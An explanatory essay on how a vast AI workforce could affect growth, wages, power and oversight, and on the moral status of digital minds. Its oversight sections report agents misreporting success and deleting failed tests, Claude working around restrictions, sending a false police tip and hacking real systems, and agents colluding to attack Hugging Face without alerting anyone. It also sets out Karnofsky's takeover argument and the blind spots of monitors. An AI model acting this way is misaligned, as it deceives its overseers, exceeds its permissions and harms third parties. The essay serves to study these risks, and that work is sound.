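The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although most of its other parts worked. Economists use the accident to illustrate the theory of weak links, in which the scarcest or worst input limits the value of all the others. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the theory to AI. He points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is not 100 million times more productive (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

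Suppose an economy needs thinking and physical work, and each accounts for half of its costs. AI then makes thinking a thousand times more plentiful, while the amount of physical work stays the same. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

output = (½ × T^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × P^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here T is the amount of thinking and P the amount of physical work, and both start at 1.

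| Elasticity of substitution | Output after thinking grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 32 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 500 |

With σ at 0.5, the formula matches Amdahl's law for a job that is half serial, so even infinite thinking would only double output. More generally, an unlimited supply of an input with a share s of costs multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinite free software would make Americans about 2 per cent richer.

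Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find support for weak links in American history. They estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, the private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth. Improving machines at tasks they already did made little difference, because the remaining human tasks limited growth. If automation continues in its usual pattern, their model predicts growth of only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060. These results are preliminary and depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each year.

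The weak-link model also produces explosive growth once machines can do the last essential human task, so it doesn't contradict Erdil and Besiroglu, who assume that AI can do all or nearly all tasks. The disagreement is about when that will happen. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts earlier automation than Jones does, and so forecasts annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, while Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent.

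The economic effects of a vast AI workforce depend heavily on robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a $100,000 robot able to do a $50,000-a-year manual job would pay for itself in less than six months, since it could work about five times as many hours as a person. But they also compare the general-purpose robots of 2025 to an extremely drunk person. Until robots improve a lot, cheap AI reasoning will make physical labor relatively scarce and better paid.

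### What happens to wages?

Once AI can do a job, employers don't have to pay a person more than the computing would cost. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo works out what this would mean for wages if AI could do every kind of work. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's economic advisory council.

Suppose an AI system needs five hours on a chip to do an hour of bookkeeping, and a chip rents for $4 an hour. The computing costs $20, so no employer will pay a human bookkeeper $30 an hour. But if she asks for $15, employers will compete to hire her, because each hour she works frees $20 worth of chips for something else. Her pay ends up at about $20. If the chip rent falls to $1, her pay falls to $5. In Restrepo's model, her pay never falls to zero, because the chips always have other valuable uses.

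Some people might keep jobs that AI could do but doesn't, such as waiting tables or performing live music. The same ceiling applies to their wages, because a restaurant would replace a waiter whose pay rose above the cost of the computing and the robot that could do his job.

Total output in this economy is proportional to the machines' computing plus the computing it would take to replace everyone who works. If the machines' computing is nine times the amount needed to replace all workers, wages make up at most 10 per cent of income, and if it is 99 times that amount, at most 1 per cent. The share shrinks even if wages don't fall, because wages stop growing while other income keeps growing, and the extra income goes to whoever owns the computers.

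Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, where they produced the same output as before. If they could earn more there, the economy would gain from the move, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved. Workers outside the zone must therefore earn at least as much on average as they did before AI.

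This argument is about the total, so many individuals could still lose. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If demand from data centres and robot factories made land and energy too expensive for people, the workers in the zone could no longer produce what they used to. Trammell and Korinek note that wages could also fall if robots became so productive that investors bought them instead of tools for human workers, because workers with fewer tools produce less.

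The losses could come gradually or suddenly. If chips are scarce, companies automate the tasks that are cheapest to automate first, and workers have time to move to others. If chips are plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, wages can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task in an occupation. Epoch AI expects demand for tokens to outgrow supply, which makes gradual losses somewhat more likely for now.

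In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate how AI could affect the economy through 2030. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. The American economy grows 15 per cent a year, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34 per cent higher. In the mildest scenario, AI makes the economy only 1.6 per cent larger. They don't say how likely each scenario is, and they leave out advances in robotics, which would threaten the construction workers' gains.

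### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to look for weak links, because AI has changed it the most and programmers leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

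| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain disappears between writing the code and releasing the program. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, which makes that human work a strong bottleneck. In the four app marketplaces they studied, the number of new apps had generally risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

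Science could run into a similar problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls checking AI-generated ideas the new bottleneck in science, and *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) warns that scientists with AI could design experiments far faster than they can run them. The same paper reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. A backlog of untested ideas wouldn't necessarily be bad, since scientists could test the best ones first.

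The GitHub study covers mainly public projects and leaves out most software that companies write for themselves. It also counts releases without measuring how good they are.

Its results suggest that people are now the bottleneck in programming, which AI has only partly automated, but they can't show how long that will last. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30 per cent, so newer tools have already had more effect on the final product. If agents could review code as reliably as they write it, an elasticity estimated from human reviewers would no longer apply. Other bottlenecks would be harder to remove, because better AI doesn't give customers more time to use apps. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can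 automate testing ideas. Mathematics could move faster than drug development, because Lean can check proofs automatically but drug trials still need patients.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into ten years or less. They use the usual growth model, in which researchers partly duplicate one another's work and ideas get harder to find. To make progress ten times as fast, the world would immediately need about 21.5 times as much research effort. Effort would then have to grow by about 40 per cent a year, instead of the usual 4 per cent, to keep up that pace as ideas got harder to find. Over the decade, that growth would multiply effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 600-fold.

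That increase is small compared with their forecasts for AI. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort matches human effort and then grows fivefold a year, or ten-millionfold in a decade. In their model, this would produce more than 300 years of progress.

The main assumption is that AI thinking can replace everything human researchers do, including laboratory work. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise this problem and consider a case where physical work and equipment make up 30 per cent of research and don't grow. The required increase then rises to several thousandfold. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase, which is still far below the increase they forecast.

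But this version sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work at 1, which means enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. Korinek, Jones and colleagues use 0.5 for the economy as a whole. At 0.5, unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold, and no number of AI researchers could produce a century of progress in a decade. In another version, based on a suggestion by Philip Trammell, researchers run out of work they can do in parallel. A ten-millionfold increase then speeds up progress about 13-fold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case "no longer seems clear".

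Defenders of the forecast reply that researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing one experiment. Progress in mathematics and computing could also raise the average rate of progress even if medicine stood still, though patients would benefit little. Their best reply is that AI could direct people, and later robots, to build more laboratories and run more experiments, so physical work would grow too. The forecast therefore depends on robots almost as much as on reasoning.

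People would also have to make decisions much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have been over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he and his colleagues would have taken a different and much riskier course if they'd had only 24 hours to decide.

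### Who controls the workforce?

Restrepo points out in his paper that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a fully automated economy nobody would miss them. People get much of their political power from being needed, since workers can strike and governments depend on taxpayers. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days.

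Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection. Whoever controls the computing controls the instances that run on it, so a small group could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation it used to need. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A president or chief executive could fill an organisation with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal.
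- Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve one person. Every copy would share that loyalty, and a model that helped to train its successor could pass it on.
- A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

A conspirator using a million instances of one model only has to change one set of weights or instructions, whereas one with a human staff has to win over many people, any of whom might warn a journalist.

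One objection is that armed force still depends on soldiers, whom AI can't yet replace. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will also have years to notice the danger. As long as some essential work needs people, they can refuse to do it, so these weak links protect human power as well as slowing growth.

However, a coup doesn't require an automated economy. Past coups have often needed only a small part of the army, as long as the rest stood aside. A group with enough drones and control of communications might seize power while people still did most ordinary jobs. Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the benefits of AI won't arrive until nearly all the weak links are gone, but misuse can do enormous damage by breaking a single link. An AI system that was superhuman only at programming could help someone hack the financial system.

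Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare an automated economy to a country that depends on oil revenue, whose rulers may neglect education and ignore voters because they don't need taxes from their citizens. Norway avoided this, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing what it earns. People who no longer had any economic leverage would need some other way to make sure the payments continued.

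### What could keep power spread out?

Competition between AI companies offers some protection, but only if the leading companies stay close together. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Rivals would also need enough chips and the independence to refuse a deal. Governments could help by buying AI for the army and civil service from several companies, so that one corrupted model could not control everything. But this wouldn't stop a head of government who could give orders to all the suppliers.

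Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for one company to cut off everyone else's access. Outside researchers can also examine them for hidden loyalties, although finding one may be very hard. But running a model takes chips, so a company with a million of them could have a vastly larger AI workforce than a university with one rack, even if both used the same model. To keep power from concentrating, open-weight models would have to stay close to the best closed ones, and many different groups would need enough computing power to run them in large numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Wider access also gives criminals and would-be dictators more capable tools.

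Coups are already illegal but succeed when nobody enforces the law, so rules would have to be working before anyone tried to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and protect the weights from tampering by insiders. They also want several institutions to share access to the most powerful capabilities. A legislature could require several officials to approve any change to the instructions of military AI, and give courts access to the records. The people and systems that enforce these rules would have to be independent of the model they were checking, because if auditors and police relied on instances of that model, one secret loyalty could disable them all.

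## Could people oversee very many AI instances, and what might be owed to them?

A large enough AI workforce would make serious mistakes every day, even if each instance were more reliable than any person. Suppose ten million instances each take a thousand actions a day, such as sending an email or changing a file. That is ten billion actions, so if one in ten million went seriously wrong, there would be a thousand serious mistakes a day.

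People couldn't check all of this. Someone who checked one action every ten seconds would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the job would take about 3.5 million people. An AI monitor could check everything, but even a very good one would raise too many alarms. If it caught 99 per cent of the serious errors and wrongly flagged one harmless action in a thousand, it would raise 990 real alarms a day and ten million false ones. At a minute per alarm, checking them would take about 21,000 people.

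The errors may also come all at once, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs. Independent errors would rarely number fewer than 900 or more than 1,100 in a day, and a company could plan for them as an insurer plans for car accidents. But a shared flaw that appeared only when a popular website changed its layout might cause no errors for 99 days and 100,000 on the hundredth. The daily average would still be a thousand, but every affected hospital and bank would need help at the same time.

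Shared flaws also make it less useful to have one instance check another. An independent checker that missed 1 error in 100 would cut the daily total from 1,000 to 10. A copy with the same blind spots might miss 60 in 100, leaving 600. But because the copies share weights, a developer who finds a flaw can correct it in all of them with one update.

Today's agents go wrong far more often than once in ten million actions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own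 work, so the rates may differ elsewhere. If ten million instances each did one session a day, a 2 per cent rate would mean 200,000 misleading reports a day.

### How long does it take to notice?

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on September 28, more than ten weeks later, and told the police on October 7. The police hadn't noticed the tip because it had gone into the site's spam.

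Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. The company said the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

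According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of these actions were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence is easy to miss because the result can look like success, with no unfinished task to prompt an investigation. Anthropic turned off internet access for its internal tests until it could catch such behaviour reliably, but turning it off is harder for customers who pay for agents that use the internet.

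Searches of old records can also miss incidents. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions for the tests ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. However, a Claude reviewer may share the blind spots of the Claude models it reviews.

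Some evidence from these incidents supports the worry about shared flaws. In one, four separate runs of the same model all attacked the same real target. In another, a model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. One copy's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what the others would do.

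Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

### Could human-level AI overpower humanity?

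Holden Karnofsky calculated in 2022 that the computing used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year. In the same Cold Takes essay, he argued that such a population could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. By defeat he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He compared the AI population to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. His argument has three main premises:

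- AI instances become numerous enough, and control enough resources, to rival humanity.
- They share the aim of overpowering people and coordinate to achieve it.
- They can prepare without people noticing in time, or protect the computers they run on from being switched off.

Karnofsky assumes the second premise for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for it to later essays. He argues that unplugging the servers might not work, because AI systems could recruit human allies or make it look as if a company's computers were still doing their normal work.

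Copies of a model need not have the same goals, which is a good reason to doubt the second premise. An instance's goals come largely from its instructions, so one copy may be defending a bank's network while another tests it for weaknesses. Context also affects their judgement. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model from its most serious incident the same evidence piece by piece, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. However, training can give every copy the same tendency, such as persistence, whatever its instructions.

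People would also have AI systems on their side. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries wouldn't help if all their AI systems coordinated. His reply makes the second premise much more demanding, because models from rival developers would have to join the same conspiracy. Defenders could make such coordination harder by using monitors from several developers, as well as simple programs that have no aims.

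A conspiracy also has to recruit members without anyone reporting it. If each of 500 instances had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting a person, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be less than 1 per cent. But if the copies share a tendency to stay silent, there might be no report, however many of them know.

Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Basu (2026) reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that about 1,200 of them found one another and organised themselves into a hierarchy. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents often recognised that attacking real companies was outside their assignment, but most continued. Investigators found only a handful that considered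 alerting OpenAI, and none that actually alerted it.

The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that agents can coordinate without permission and that other agents may not report them. It is much weaker evidence that agents would try to overpower humanity, since these agents were trying to beat a test. Most of the tens of thousands of agents also didn't join the group, though many may never have found it.

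Karnofsky expected some warning signs before a takeover but doubted that people could always act on them in time, since revolutions can also start suddenly. This warning did lead OpenAI to slow its development of new models while it strengthened its safeguards, and it led more than 100 companies to sign a letter about AI-powered cyberattacks.

### What if every agent does as it is told?

A large population of agents could cause harm even if each one obeyed its owner. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways this can happen. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in one another's way, as when two cars trying to avoid a collision swerve in the same direction. In conflict, agents have different goals, and making each agent loyal to its owner doesn't help if the owners are rivals. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want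 them to compete. For example, shops' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to.

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, so they may not see these problems before release. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing groups of agents. They also recommend creating institutions and infrastructure for them, including secure ways for agents to interact, monitoring that protects privacy, and rules about who is liable when no single system caused the harm.

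Financial markets already have some institutions of this kind. On May 6, 2010, automated trading contributed to a crash in which American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Exchanges now pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. An AI company could pause every instance of a model if reports of one type of failure suddenly increased. This would limit the damage from a shared flaw, but a hospital that depended on the model would need a backup.

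Rules that agents make themselves can also restrain them. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent vetoed another's plan to contact a real person, and the second agent obeyed. But the group's rules mostly helped it pursue an attack that nobody had authorised.

### Who can judge work that nobody understands?

People can oversee work they couldn't do themselves if checking it is easier than doing it. The clearest case is a proof in Lean, such as the one of the Riemann hypothesis. People can rely on it without reading the code, as long as they have checked that the formal statement means what they think it means.

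Most work has no exact statement to prove. A programmer can define what it means for a list to be in order and prove that a program always sorts correctly. But nobody can write an equally exact definition of a fair tax system or a kind reply to a grieving customer. Even when a proof is possible, it covers only what someone thought to specify. A proof that a program gives the right answers doesn't rule out an attacker learning a secret from how long each answer takes.

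The amount of work to review is also a problem. Genewein and colleagues mention a project that translated the 500,000 lines of the program Bun into another programming language in under two weeks. A person reviewing 400 lines an hour would need about seven months of full working days to read the result. Automatic tests are much faster, but less reassuring if the agent can delete the ones it fails.

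Reviewers could instead check a random sample. If 2 per cent of sessions contain a misleading report, 150 randomly chosen sessions will include at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Rare errors need far larger samples. To be 95 per cent confident that serious errors occur less than once in ten million actions, a company would have to check about 30 million actions and find none. The ten million instances would take that many actions in about four minutes, but reviewers would still have to judge them all. Sampling also doesn't help if reviewers can't recognise a mistake.

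AI critics could help people oversee many AI instances. Suppose an agent writes a 300-page financial plan, and a second agent points out that a formula on page 212 counts the same income twice. A person can confirm that mistake in a minute without understanding the rest of the plan. Some researchers would go further and have two agents argue opposite sides before a human judge. But if a critic finds nothing wrong, the plan may be sound, or the critic may have missed the same flaw as the agent that wrote it.

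Developers also test models before releasing them. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built. A score is useful only if the model behaves similarly in tests and in real work.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of the test's purpose raised its score and an incorrect one lowered it. The models may therefore have failed partly because they misunderstood what the testers wanted. These tests made the models look less safe than they were in practice, but other tests could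 make them look safer.

### Would it matter how many instances there are?

If AI instances had interests, such as an interest in not suffering, people would have to consider how to treat them as well as how to control them. Many people think no current AI system has any welfare. Language models learned to write about feelings from text by people who had them, so when a model writes that it is sad, this is little evidence that it feels anything. Some philosophers and scientists think consciousness requires a living body. *The Abstraction Fallacy*, the Google DeepMind paper on consciousness, denies that computation alone could produce experience.

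In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against several scientific theories of consciousness. They concluded that none was a strong candidate but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. AI has changed a great deal since then. *Digital Minds*, a paper on research questions in this area, points out that designs that produce consciousness might have little or no commercial value. But some influential researchers are trying to make AI more capable by adding features that certain theories associate with consciousness. If those features proved profitable, copying could quickly create a huge conscious population.

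Shared weights also make the moral risk unusual. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that a certain model can suffer, and 100 million instances of it are running. The expected number that can suffer is 100,000, but the actual number is probably either zero or close to 100 million, since the copies all have the same design. Precautions that require little sacrifice make sense. For example, Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so that retiring a model needn't be permanent. It is much harder to say how much people should give up because of such a small chance.

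In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what would follow if AI systems had moral status. They argue that digital minds could get far more well-being than people from the same resources, because they could need fewer resources to live, think faster, or enjoy more intense pleasures. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months of life.

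A simple utilitarian who wanted to maximise total well-being would then give everything to the digital minds, even if humanity died out. Many people reject that kind of utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary principles of equal treatment also cause difficulties. Suppose a country of 100 million people pays everyone an equal share of $1 trillion a year, or $10,000 each. If 900 million instances qualify too, each share falls to $1,000, which might be enough for an instance to live on comfortably but not for a person.

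*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that the original paper seems to conflate the claim that a single digital mind could benefit more from resources than any person with the claim that digital minds could outweigh people by being numerous. The difference matters to anyone who thinks that no number of small benefits can outweigh one person's life. But the objection doesn't solve the problem with equal payments, which arises from large numbers alone.

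Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and people get 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving digital minds everything. They think it could be more than 90 per cent as good for people as keeping everything, because digital minds might make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be enormous. Without that growth, the deal would be terrible for people, and they would need some way to make sure that a far larger and faster population kept to it.

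### One vote per copy?

Democracy would be even harder to adapt. If every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most chips could win any election. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could duplicate themselves, anyone who did so might have to share a single vote with their copies. Someone who made 99 copies would then have a hundredth of a vote, and so would each copy. This would stop people from winning elections by making copies, but would leave each copy with almost no political power, even if its interests mattered as much as anyone else's.

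It is also unclear what to count. A data centre can run far more instances when each has a short input, so if each instance had a vote, the owner could create millions of extra voters just by shortening the inputs. Many instances last for only one conversation. If two copies process exactly the same text in the same way, philosophers may disagree about whether there are two minds or one mind running twice.

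Having interests doesn't automatically give someone a vote. Children and foreign visitors can't vote in most national elections, but the law still protects them from cruelty. A country could similarly protect AI instances without deciding how many votes they should have. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have often justified oppression with arguments for favouring their own group, and that digital minds might become closer members of a community than strangers abroad are.

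A developer could also decide how its copies would vote, because training shapes what they prefer. If it had 100 million voting copies, it would have more control over an election than any political party has had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect human interests, which might keep their proposed compromise stable. They also ask whether it would be wrong to design someone's preferences to ensure their consent. Parents try to pass on their values too, but their children can reject them.
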